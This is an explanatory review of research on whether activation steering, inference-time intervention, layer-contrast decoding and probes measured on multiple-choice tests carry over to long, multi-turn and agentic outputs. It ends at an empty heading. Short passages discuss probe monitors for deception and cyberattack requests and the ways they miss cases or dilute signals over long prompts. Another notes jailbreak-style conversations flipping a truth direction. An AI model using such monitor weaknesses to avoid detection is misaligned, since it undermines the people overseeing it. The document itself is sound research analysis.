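# Do behaviour interventions validated on short answers hold up in long and agentic outputs?

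## What the interventions do and how short-answer tests score them

A behaviour intervention alters what a language model does while it runs, without retraining it. The usual aims are to make the model more truthful, less flattering or more likely to refuse dangerous requests. Steering, the best-known kind, adds a vector to the model's internal activations. Decoding-time methods leave the activations unchanged and alter how the model picks its next word. Probes are small classifiers that check the activations for signs of a property such as deception, without affecting the output.

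Researchers validated most of these methods on short-answer tests, in which a model picks an option letter or gives one brief reply. Models now write long reports, hold conversations of many turns and work as agents that call tools in a loop and read the results. Researchers disagree about how far an effect measured on short answers carries over to these outputs. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what each method does inside the model and what a short-answer score measures.

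### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and generates its reply one token at a time. It represents each token as a long vector that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back in. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and each head adds its own contribution to the stream. Llama 2 7B Chat, the Meta model used in much of the early steering work, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers at each token position.

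At the top of the stack the model converts the vector at the last position into one score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, write in roughly this form:

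P(reply | prompt) = π(y₁ | prompt) × π(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, and π is the model's estimated probability for the next token. The product has one factor for a one-letter answer and 500 for a 500-token reply, where every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written under the intervention.

### Contrastive activation addition

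In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced the steering method that most later work takes as its reference point, usually shortened to CAA. It begins with pairs of prompts. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, gives a typical item, for a behaviour called myopic reward: the model may have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One copy of the question ends with the letter for taking the 10 dollars, which matches the behaviour. The other copy ends with the letter for waiting. The researcher runs the model on both copies, records the residual stream at one chosen layer at the position of the answer letter, and subtracts one record from the other. Averaging these differences over N questions gives the steering vector:

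v = (1/N) Σ [ h(question, matching letter) − h(question, opposite letter) ]

Because the two copies differ in a single token, whatever the question happens to be about largely cancels out. What remains should be the direction along which the model represents the behaviour. During generation the researcher adds that direction back at the same layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α is the steering strength, positive to push towards the behaviour and negative to push away from it. Panickssery and colleagues add the same vector at every position after the user's prompt, so they add it about 500 times in a 500-token reply.

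Im and Li give a mathematical reason to prefer the plain average. They look for the constant vector v that, when added to the "opposite" activations h⁻, brings them closest to the "matching" activations h⁺, as measured by the expected squared error E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². The mean difference minimises this error, just as the mean is the best single guess at a set of numbers under squared error. However, the theorem applies to the activations used in the pairs, which in CAA come from answer letters. It doesn't cover the states a model passes through three paragraphs into an essay. It also concerns average error, so a vector that is optimal in this sense can still push some individual inputs the wrong way.

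Panickssery and colleagues first validated the method on two-option questions, using 50 held-out questions for each of seven behaviours, in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat. They measured the average probability of the letter that matches the behaviour. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people modify the model, the 13B score was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = +1 and 0.45 at α = −1. Adding the sycophancy vector barely changed the sycophancy score, which went from 0.63 to 0.60. They also tested CAA on freely written answers, because it would be of little use if it didn't work there. Larger multipliers spoiled the text, a problem that letter probabilities alone would not have revealed, so they kept α small.

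Plain addition is still used as a baseline. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two selective methods, which correct a token's activation only when it falls on the wrong side of a learned boundary.

### Inference-time intervention

Some months before CAA, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced ITI in *Inference-Time Intervention*. ITI aims to make a model more truthful by steering it at a few attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. They turned the true and false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions written to draw out common misconceptions, into 5,918 labelled question-and-answer pairs. For each attention head in LLaMA-7B, they trained a separate classifier to tell true answers from false ones, using only that head's output at the last token.

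Many heads did no better than a coin toss. The best one classified 83.3% of the validation answers correctly. Li and colleagues ranked the heads by this accuracy and settled on the top 48. For each selected head they computed a direction θ, running from the average activation on false answers to the average on true ones, and the spread σ of the activations along it. As the model generates each token, ITI shifts the head's output:

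head output → head output + α σ θ

With α at 15, the shift is fifteen standard deviations. All the other heads stay as they were.

Li and colleagues reported results on both TruthfulQA tracks, multiple-choice and generation. The main score for generated answers multiplies the share that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. ITI raised that score from 30.5% to 43.5%. Multiple-choice accuracy, which depends on whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the false ones, went from 25.7% to 25.9%. So a short-answer test can also miss an effect that appears when the model writes, and anyone who ran only the multiple-choice track would probably have dropped the method. The generated answers were still brief replies to single questions.

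### Contrasting two layers

Layer-contrast decoding adjusts a model's token probabilities without adding anything to its activations. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) favours tokens whose probability rises from earlier to later layers, because factual knowledge tends to enter a model's predictions in the later layers. In the paper's example, the model has to name the capital of Washington State. The probability of "Seattle", a plausible but wrong answer, stays similar from layer to layer, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the later layers.

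At each step the method computes the usual next-token probabilities q from the final layer. It also applies the model's output map to a set of earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there. From these it picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the final ones, by a standard measure of distance between distributions called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If r stands for the probabilities at that early layer, each token t gets the score

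score(t) = log [ q(t) / r(t) ] if q(t) ≥ 0.1 × the highest q, and −∞ otherwise

and a softmax over the scores gives the new probabilities. The cutoff keeps out tokens that the final layer already considers implausible, whose ratios can be large by accident. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose both layers give "Seattle" 0.5, while "Olympia" goes from 0.1 at the early layer to 0.4 at the final one. Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle. The ratios are 1 and 4, so if only these two tokens pass the cutoff, DoLa gives Olympia a probability of 0.8.

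Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and from FACTOR, a factuality test built on longer passages, and then on generated answers and step-by-step reasoning. With DoLa, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on the strictest multiple-choice measure rose from 25.6% to 32.2%, and its true-and-informative score on generated answers rose from 26.9% to 40.8%. The 33B model's accuracy on the strictest measure fell slightly, from 31.7% to 30.5%. The contrasted probabilities also made the model more likely to repeat sentences it had already written, especially in long chains of reasoning, so Chuang and colleagues added a repetition penalty.

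### Probes

A probe does not change the output, so it cannot spoil the text. Its mistakes are missed cases and false alarms. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version is a linear classifier on activations from a middle layer. It multiplies the activation xⱼ at each token by a learned weight vector w, averages over the n tokens of the text, adds a constant b and squashes the result into a number between 0 and 1:

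score = sigmoid( (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ + b )

If the score exceeds a chosen threshold, the system raises a flag. This costs very little, since the model has computed the activations anyway.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the probe flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A probe with a high AUROC may still not be usable as a monitor, because a monitor needs a specific threshold, and the error rates there may be too high. If a probe scores each step of an agent's work separately, with a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, it would flag about 40% of harmless 50-step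 tasks at least once.

The formula also dilutes the signal in long prompts. Because it averages over all tokens, ten incriminating tokens get a tenth of the weight in a 100-token prompt and a thousandth in a 10,000-token one. Kramár and colleagues cite this dilution as a reason for designing probes that use the highest-scoring token instead.

### How a two-option test turns logits into a score

In a typical two-option test the prompt ends just before the answer letter. The researcher runs the model once and reads off two logits, one for the letter that matches the behaviour and one for the other. Braun, following earlier work, takes their difference as the measure of how strongly the model leans towards the behaviour:

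gap = logit(matching letter) − logit(other letter)

If only the two letters count, the probability of the matching one is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)). The effect of steering is the gap with the vector minus the gap without it.

If the unsteered model has a gap of 0.8 on a question, the matching letter has a probability of 0.69. Steering that widens the gap to 2.0 raises the probability to 0.88, so the score gains 19 points. This gain occurs without the model writing a sentence, and the model would have chosen the same letter without steering.

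Some researchers count choices instead. In a multiple-choice experiment in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), for instance, the letter with the higher logit counts as the answer, and the score is accuracy. By that rule the example shows no gain. But when the two logits are nearly equal, a small shift can flip the answer. Moving the gap from −0.1 to +0.1 does so, although the probability rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. Im and Li report both measures, which can differ widely. With CAA applied, a set of questions on self-awareness scored 65% by average probability and 80% by accuracy. Averages also don't show which questions steering moves in the wrong direction, so Braun separately reports the share of questions on which steering narrows the gap.

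Any sufficiently large disturbance to the residual stream will shift the logits, whatever its direction. To show that the direction matters, researchers repeat the test with a matched random control, a random vector of the same length as the steering vector. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) averages the effect of five such vectors and subtracts it from the steering vector's effect. If steering widened a gap by 1.2 and the random vectors widened it by 0.3 on average, the effect attributed to the direction would be 0.9. Li and colleagues ran an early check of this kind for ITI, tuning the strength separately for each direction. A random direction raised the true-and-informative score from 30.5% to 31.2%, while the truthful direction raised it to 42.3%.

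### Longer formats and what each one adds

In a free reply, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from given options. The intervention now acts at every token, and each new token depends on the steered text before it. The model also has to stay fluent and end its reply. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares replies to the same prompt under negative, zero and positive steering. In 12 of 288 such triplets, at least one reply had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that cannot show up when the model only chooses between two letters. Building the vector is also harder. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) points out that a free reply has no single token at which to record the behaviour, whereas CAA can use the answer letter.

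Free text also has no correct letter to check, so researchers usually score it with an LLM judge, a second language model that grades each reply against a rubric. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the behaviour a reply showed on a scale of 1 to 10. They warned that such ratings can shift with the wording of the instructions, and compared a sample with their own ratings. Herbster and colleagues ask their judge for two scores from 0 to 100, one for the trait and one for coherence, because a reply can be full of honest-sounding phrases but incoherent. Gao and colleagues took the median of three judges and checked it against 180 replies scored by people, with a correlation of 0.93. They also found that multiple-choice and open-ended tests of the same vector can give different results. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes open-ended generation with an LLM judge as the standard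 setting for work on steering. These evaluations still mostly score single replies.

In a report or story of several thousand words, an intervention's effect has to last beyond the opening paragraphs, and applying the same intervention thousands of times must not make the text repetitive. A long factual answer also contains many claims, and an intervention that corrects one may leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

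In a conversation, the user may change the subject, object or ask for something the steering works against, and the model's earlier steered replies stay in the context as examples of how it talks. Models also store and reuse intermediate results for past tokens, so a vector added in the first turn still influences the twentieth. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in a 20-turn test on Qwen3-8B, the share of CAA replies that were both fluent and on topic fell from 36% to 10% as the model fell into repetition loops. Such results are scarce because, as Herbster and colleagues note, nearly all evaluations of steering use a single turn.

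When a model calls a tool, it outputs a structured command for a program to execute instead of prose. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives models three options: call a suitable tool, ask the user for missing information, or abstain because no tool fits. An intervention derived from text has to influence that decision and leave the command valid, with the right function and arguments. Even training a behaviour into a model does not guarantee that it will carry over to tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls.

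A complete agent task involves many such calls. The full record of steps, calls and results is called the trajectory, and much of it is text that the model did not write, such as error messages, web pages and file contents. The steering vector's training pairs probably contained nothing similar. Each action also changes the situation for the next, so a small early distortion can make the whole task fail, and the agent has to finish the job as well as show the intended behaviour. A score for the opening decision alone can miss later problems. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a steering method based on principal components slightly beat ordinary prompting at that decision on Qwen3-8B, 42.0% to 40.5%, but did worse on the follow-up, 16.25% to 24.5%.

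## Three positions on whether short-answer results carry over

Researchers who agree on how these methods work still draw different conclusions from a good short-answer score. Some expect the effect to appear in any format, as long as the steering vector comes from good examples and is added at the right layer. Others expect it to shrink when a model writes freely, talks for many turns or uses tools. Gao and colleagues doubt that the score can predict either outcome, because it doesn't show what the vector changed. These positions overlap. Herbster and colleagues, for instance, are optimistic about steering but accept that single-turn tests have overestimated its effect.

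### Why effects might carry over

The optimistic case starts from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents concepts such as honesty or refusal as directions in its activations. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write an activation roughly as

h = β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + … + ε

where each r is a concept's direction, each β is how strongly the concept is present, and ε is whatever remains. Steering towards honesty raises honesty's β. If later layers use that number in the same way whether the next token is an option letter or a word in the third paragraph of an essay, a vector found with option letters should also work on essays.

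Panickssery and colleagues had some evidence for this. At the answer position, activations always split into a cluster for A and a cluster for B, regardless of behaviour. About a third of the way through the layers, a second split appears between answers that match the behaviour and answers that don't. For refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat, it appears suddenly at layer 10. When they applied the vectors to freely written answers, GPT-4's ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviours. They also fine-tuned the 7B model on the same multiple-choice answers. For sycophancy, their steering method, CAA, carried over to free answers but the fine-tuning did not. They suggest that steering may generalise better because it uses a representation the model already has.

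Optimists mainly explain failures in three ways. The first is poor training pairs. Im and Li point out that a vector can only be as good as the separation between matching and opposite examples in the data. The second is choosing the wrong layer. Herbster and colleagues blame these two problems for other groups' weak results. The third is applying the vector at the same strength to every input, including those that needed no change. On corrigibility questions where Llama 2 7B Chat already favoured the matching letter, Im and Li found that CAA lowered that letter's probability by 44 points on average.

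These explanations are plausible, but researchers could use them to excuse almost any failure unless they fix the pairs, layer and strength in advance. The supporting evidence is also narrower than it looks. Im and Li built new vectors from free-text pairs for their free-text test, so only their method for building vectors transferred. They also did not study new kinds of input. Herbster and colleagues took their vectors from the model's own free-form replies. Their honesty direction worked in settings as different as a lying benchmark and a multi-agent deception game, which is good evidence for a shared direction but not that vectors made from option letters would carry over.

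The shared direction doesn't always exist. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separates true from false yes/no answers. After they replayed an existing conversation about a model's consciousness, the direction still separated true from false on general science questions. On questions about the conversation's own topic, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, it flipped, so false answers scored as factual. Steering along such a direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. These were role-play and jailbreak-style conversations, and a science-fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect. *Behavior Beyond Text* compared the refusal directions in chat and in tool use and found that they were aligned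 in three of five models and substantially rotated in the other two.

### Why short tests might overstate effects

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should measure steering in the setting where they mean to use it. In their example, CAA is used to steer a model towards corrigibility, and the prompt asks whether the model authorises a change to its programming to make its tone more formal. The steered model picks the option that authorises the change when the prompt lists two options, but without them it replies that it cannot change its speech patterns without proper authorisation.

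One example shows only that this can happen, so Pres and colleagues also ran a larger test. They took open-ended prompts, had GPT-4 write one reply that matched the target behaviour and one that opposed it, and checked whether steering made the matching replies more likely and the opposing ones less likely. On the examples where the unsteered model's preference was weakest, ITI for truthfulness did both. CAA for corrigibility made the opposing replies less likely, but it also made the matching ones slightly less likely. They conclude that some interventions work less well than earlier papers reported. Because GPT-4 wrote all the replies, the test doesn't measure how a steered model's own text affects what it writes next.

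They also found a case in which reading the output understates the effect. A model steered to be short-sighted still wrote that it would prefer to wait a year for a better car. But at the word where it stated its preference, "immediate" had a probability of 0.39, level with "latter", so another sample could have gone the other way. They therefore want evaluations to measure the model's confidence as well as assess its text. They also ask for comparisons with the unsteered model and for scores that are comparable across behaviours.

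Cai and colleagues extend the argument to agents. They say most benchmarks test one behaviour in one static prompt, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean useful control over an agent. In their tests, prompting beat every steering method at following instructions and at follow-up steps.

Some sceptics accept that a steering vector that works on its original kind of question usually works on other kinds too, and they recommend a quick check across a few contexts. They worry more that many behaviours can't be steered at all, and that steering damages the quality of the text.

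A result from November 2026 doesn't fit either camp neatly. When *How Far Can You Steer?* moved from two-option questions to free generation, sycophancy behaved as the optimists would predict, with a mean score of 1.35 under negative steering, 2.29 under none and 2.77 under positive steering. Negative steering lowered refusal from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. "Overstated" is a fair description of the refusal result, but hallucination shows a different problem, because the direction of steering no longer determined whether the score rose or fell.

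### Why a short-answer gain may not identify what changed

Gao and colleagues raise a more basic problem. Suppose a test asks whether some conduct is taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C), and a researcher builds a vector that favours "expected". The vector raises the probability of C. It may do so by strengthening the judgement that the conduct is expected, or by making the model favour the letter C. The score is the same either way, but the two could affect an essay very differently, because an essay contains no option letters.

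The remedy is to keep the vector fixed and reassign the answer letters. In their tests, the effect sometimes followed the original letters and sometimes the meaning of the answers, depending on the model and the dataset. They therefore require different evidence for different claims. A claim only that a score moved requires a comparison with matched random controls. A claim that the vector tracks the meaning of the answers requires a test with reassigned letters. A claim about control over generated text requires generated text, scored independently of the multiple-choice result.

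Gao and colleagues don't treat the short-answer score as even a rough upper limit on the effect, since a vector could leave the answer letters unchanged and still change how the model writes. Their objection therefore differs from that of sceptics who expect the effect to shrink in longer outputs, who still accept the score as a rough upper limit.

### What follows if errors compound

Arithmetic gives the sceptics a general argument about length. If each step of a task succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 steps succeed 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps n at which a model with step accuracy p still has a success rate of s:

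n ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, a model that gets 95% of steps right manages about 14 steps, and one that gets 99% right manages about 69. The formula assumes every step has the same chance of success, errors are independent and the model never recovers from a mistake.

Applying the argument to steering also assumes that one lapse spoils the whole output. That is reasonable when the behaviour is keeping a password secret, but not when it is tone, because an assistant that is warm in 95% of its replies is still warm in 95% of them after a thousand. The argument is strongest for side effects. If steering cuts an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 98%, the loss would barely show in a short test, but the chance of completing 50 steps without an error would fall from 61% to 36%.

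This worry predates steering. Language models are trained on text that people wrote but generate by continuing their own text, a mismatch called exposure bias. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that this mismatch causes errors to accumulate with length. It also found that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text, does not capture this accumulation because it only measures the average error per step. A score based on a single answer letter cannot capture it either.

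Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that errors concentrate at a few decisive points, so the exponent should be the number of those points, and success falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts. If a 500-token answer has ten decisive points and the model gets each right 95% of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time. If the same 95% applied to all 500 tokens, it would succeed practically 0% of the time. Once the number of decisive points stops growing, extra length no longer lowers the chance of success.

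Data on real agents haven't settled which picture is right. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a person. He has since dropped that hypothesis and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls as the agent proceeds. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and half a 20% risk. The average risk among tasks still running falls from 10.5% at the first step to about 3% at the eleventh because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task stays the same.

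Zhao also ran four experiments with two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the early steps that both versions of the task shared. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. So a step accuracy measured on a short task may be too high to use in the formula for a long one. None of this work involved steering or measured how it changes these rates.

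### What follows if a model continues its own pattern

The optimists have a reply to the compounding argument. A model reads its own earlier text, so a push that changes the opening may keep influencing the rest. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account. They treat steering as a change in the model's initial leaning and examples in the context as evidence, and find that the two add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its alternative:

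log-odds = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here b is the unsteered leaning, α is the steering strength, and N is the number of examples of the behaviour in the context. The exponent k is below 1, so each further example has less effect. The constants a and γ are fitted to the model. For five personas in Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 128 examples, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

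As a hypothetical example, suppose the initial log-odds of the behaviour are −4, a probability of 2%. Steering that adds 2 raises the probability to 12%. If earlier examples in the context add 3, the probability is 27% without steering and 73% with it. The same steering therefore raises the probability by 10 points without the examples and 46 points with them, so a short test can understate an effect as well as overstate it. If a steered model's own replies count as examples, the behaviour should strengthen as the conversation goes on. The experiments did not test this, because the researchers supplied the examples and the model answered yes or no. Under the formula, text that goes against the behaviour lowers the log-odds, so enough of it could cancel the effect of steering.

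Zhu and Zhu tested brief steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after a short span, sometimes a single token. Across four models and five tasks, it often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the model's other abilities. It also worked when the target was the format of a final answer that followed a stretch of reasoning, though keeping to an answer format is an easier test than staying honest through an agent task. Their theorems show when changing one token's activation has the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt, but the match can weaken as the model's later states move away from the state they computed the change for.

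The same mechanism can sustain mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote the history to vary its share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering were largely immune. If reasoning reduces the effect of earlier errors, it might also reduce the effect of an early push, though the formatting result gives some reason to doubt that.

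This assumes that the model treats its earlier output as a pattern to continue. That is plausible for a story or a chat, but in an agent's trajectory, tool results and error messages may dilute or contradict the pattern.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to several questions that experiments can address:

1. Does a multiple-choice gain come from the behaviour itself or from the answer labels? Optimists usually assume the behaviour, and Gao and colleagues want a separate test.
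2. Does the effect appear in free replies and long writing? Optimists expect it to, given good pairs and the right layer, while sceptics expect a weaker effect or none.
3. Does it last through long outputs and conversations? Compounding suggests that it fades or damages the text, and self-conditioning that it can sustain itself.
4. Does control over words extend to tool calls? This depends partly on whether the model uses the same direction for both.
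5. Can a steered agent still complete a whole task? Even a small loss of accuracy per step could outweigh a gain in behaviour.
6. Do probes trained on short texts work on long contexts and agent records? They also need a stable direction, but they cannot start a feedback loop.
7. Do decoding-time methods that improve short factual answers improve long ones? Contrasting two layers doesn't rely on a concept direction, so the optimists' main argument doesn't cover it.
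8. Can researchers measure the effects well enough to tell? A weak result on a long output may reflect a poor intervention or an unreliable judge.

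## Whether a multiple-choice gain shows a change in behaviour

A steering vector can raise a multiple-choice score by making the model favour a letter instead of a judgement. Researchers build the vector from the average difference between two sets of activations. If "expected" was option C in every training question and "taboo" was option A, that difference includes both the change of judgement and the change from being about to write A to being about to write C. A test with the same labels cannot separate the two.

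### Moving the letters while the vector stays the same

In August 2026 Gao and colleagues published an audit that does separate them. They worked mainly with NormBank, a dataset of judgements about what people may do in particular situations. Each pair of prompts shares a setting and a behaviour and differs only in the circumstances. For example, cooking on a boat counts as "expected" if the person is the chef and "taboo" if the person is the engineer.

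When building the vectors, they always labelled the options A = taboo, B = normal and C = expected. For each of three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, normal to expected), they ran a model on up to 2,048 pairs, recorded the residual stream at the last token before the answer and averaged the differences. They then fixed the vector, layer and steering strength, and tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on up to 512 new pairs per contrast.

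Finally they reassigned the letters on the same test questions and took two measurements from each run. For a vector that points from "taboo" to "expected", these are

letter effect = change in [ log P(C) − log P(A) ]

meaning effect = change in [ log P(letter now standing for "expected") − log P(letter now standing for "taboo") ]

The change is the value with steering minus the value without it, minus the average change from five matched random controls. Under the original labels the two formulas are identical, and both effects averaged 4.63. These are differences of logarithms, so steering multiplied the odds of the target letter over the source letter by about 100 (e^4.63). On an ordinary short-answer test, that would look like a great success.

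When the letters are reassigned so that A means normal, B expected and C taboo, a vector that tracks the judgement should still favour "expected" and so raise B. Instead, steering raised the odds of C, the old target letter, about 22-fold (a letter effect of 3.07), even though C now meant "taboo". The odds of the intended judgement fell to about 38% of their unsteered value (a meaning effect of −0.97).

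| A | B | C | Letter effect | Meaning effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The letter effect is larger than the meaning effect in all five reassignments. Once all three labels have moved, any push on a letter favours some wrong label, so a negative meaning effect doesn't imply that the vector contains the opposite of the intended judgement. If a vector affected only letters, raising one as much as it lowered another and leaving the third unchanged, its meaning effect in the −0.97 row would be minus half the letter effect, or about −1.5. The measured effect is less negative, so the vector probably carries some of the intended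 judgement.

Confusion about the new answer key doesn't explain the result. The models' unsteered accuracy averaged only 47% to 51%, depending on the model, but it stayed above the one-in-three chance level under every assignment. Gao and colleagues also looked at just the pairs that a model had classified correctly under all six assignments, and the letter effect was still the larger one.

### Letter, row or meaning

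Even with labels reassigned, an apparent preference for C could be a preference for the bottom row, because option A was always in the top row and option C in the bottom one. To separate the two, the audit crossed the six label assignments with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, giving 108 conditions for every vector and test pair.

In one condition, X stands for expected, Y for taboo and Z for normal, listed in the order Z, X, Y. One vector was built to go from taboo (A, top row) to expected (C, bottom row). If it tracks meaning, it should raise X relative to Y. If it tracks the identifier's place in its own sequence, where X corresponds to A and Z to C, it should raise Z relative to X. If it tracks the row, it should raise Y relative to Z. The table gives the average effects, this time without subtracting random controls.

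| Model | Meaning | Identifier | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The identifier mattered more than the row in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. Its effect also depended heavily on which identifiers were used. In Gemma it was 3.36 with A/B/C, 0.28 with X/Y/Z and 0.42 with numbers. So the effect that carried over was mostly a push on the letters used in training, with a weaker push on their counterparts.

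### Later layers and a small part of the vector

The letter effect depends on which layer the researcher steers. Gao and colleagues compared four depths, rescaling the vectors to the same length and measuring changes in the options' probabilities. At 50% of the model's depth, the meaning effect was slightly larger than the letter effect, by 0.06. The letter effect was larger at the other three depths, by 0.10 at 62.5%, 0.24 at 75% and 0.21 at 87.5%.

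This limits how far the headline numbers apply. The main audit steers at about 75% of the model's depth, whereas the CAA vectors that Pres and colleagues tested in Llama 2 7B Chat came from layer 13 of 32. Letter-following is probably a smaller problem for vectors added that early, although the comparison of depths didn't include Llama 2.

To find which part of the vector was responsible, the audit calculated how each letter's logit responds to small changes in the residual stream. For any two letters there is a direction in which a small nudge changes the model's preference between them fastest. Across training prompts, 4 to 16 dimensions were enough to capture over 90% of these directions, in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions. The steering vector then splits into a part inside that small space and a remainder at right angles to it:

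v = v(inside) + v(remainder)

The inside part has 15.4% of the vector's squared length and alone produced 96.3% of the letter effect. The remainder has 84.6% of the squared length and produced 1.0% of the letter effect. It is not a clean vector for social norms, because its meaning effect was only 0.006 on the probability scale, compared with 0.018 for the full vector. Removing the inside part therefore removes nearly all of the letter effect, but also nearly all of the steering.

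Another check replaced the steering vector with the average of those letter-preference directions, which was built without comparing taboo situations with expected ones. Scaled to the same length as the original vector, the average produced about twice the letter effect (0.42 against 0.22). A vector can therefore produce a large gain under the original labels without containing any information about norms.

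When Gao and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and options, the letter effect fell by 98%. The meaning effect fell too, so recording earlier didn't help.

That seems to conflict with *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026), which found that vectors for steering free replies work best when taken just before an answer. These succeeded 48% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for vectors taken from finished answers alone. The two findings are compatible if the state just before an answer mainly represents what the model is about to write, which would be the start of the behaviour after an open question but a letter after a list of options. Neither group tested this explanation directly.

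### Where meaning wins

The pattern isn't universal. On NormBank, an ITI-style method that steers selected attention heads gave the same result as CAA in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Gao and colleagues excluded Llama because steering its heads didn't raise the score even under the original labels. Its best head still distinguished the labels with 78.5% accuracy.

They repeated the CAA audit on MNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Averaged over the four models, the letter effect was again the larger one under all five reassignments, but for Qwen it was the smaller one under all five.

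On Social Chemistry 101, in which models label everyday actions as bad, OK or good, the averages favoured meaning under every reassignment. The dataset could explain this, but the vectors were also added at layer 16 of Llama and Mistral instead of layer 23, and the comparison of depths suggests that earlier layers favour meaning anyway. The strength of the vectors and how examples were paired also differed, so the experiment can't show which change mattered.

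The fixed labels in the main audit also made letter-following likely. When the researchers averaged vectors built under all six label assignments, the average lead over the 108 conditions went from 0.58 for the identifier to 0.96 for meaning, and only Mistral still slightly favoured the identifier. The gain under the original labels fell from 4.62 to 1.26, so most of it apparently came from the letters. When the models had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the gain rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

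Even on whole words, a push towards the word "expected" could explain much of the original vector's gain of 2.85. A vector built from prompts that only named a label, with no scenario, gained 2.62 on the same test. The vectors also didn't make the models better at telling situations apart. With the original vector and labels, the models were about 1.5 percentage points worse at ranking the two situations in a pair than with random vectors. A constant push towards "expected" wouldn't be expected to improve this ranking, because it applies to the engineer as much as to the chef.

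By contrast, the hallucination and refusal vectors published with CAA for Llama 2 don't mainly track the answer letter. When Gao and colleagues swapped the letters A and B on the test questions and left the answer texts alone, the vectors' effects stayed at 94% to 110% of their original size.

### Balanced letters and unreliable averages

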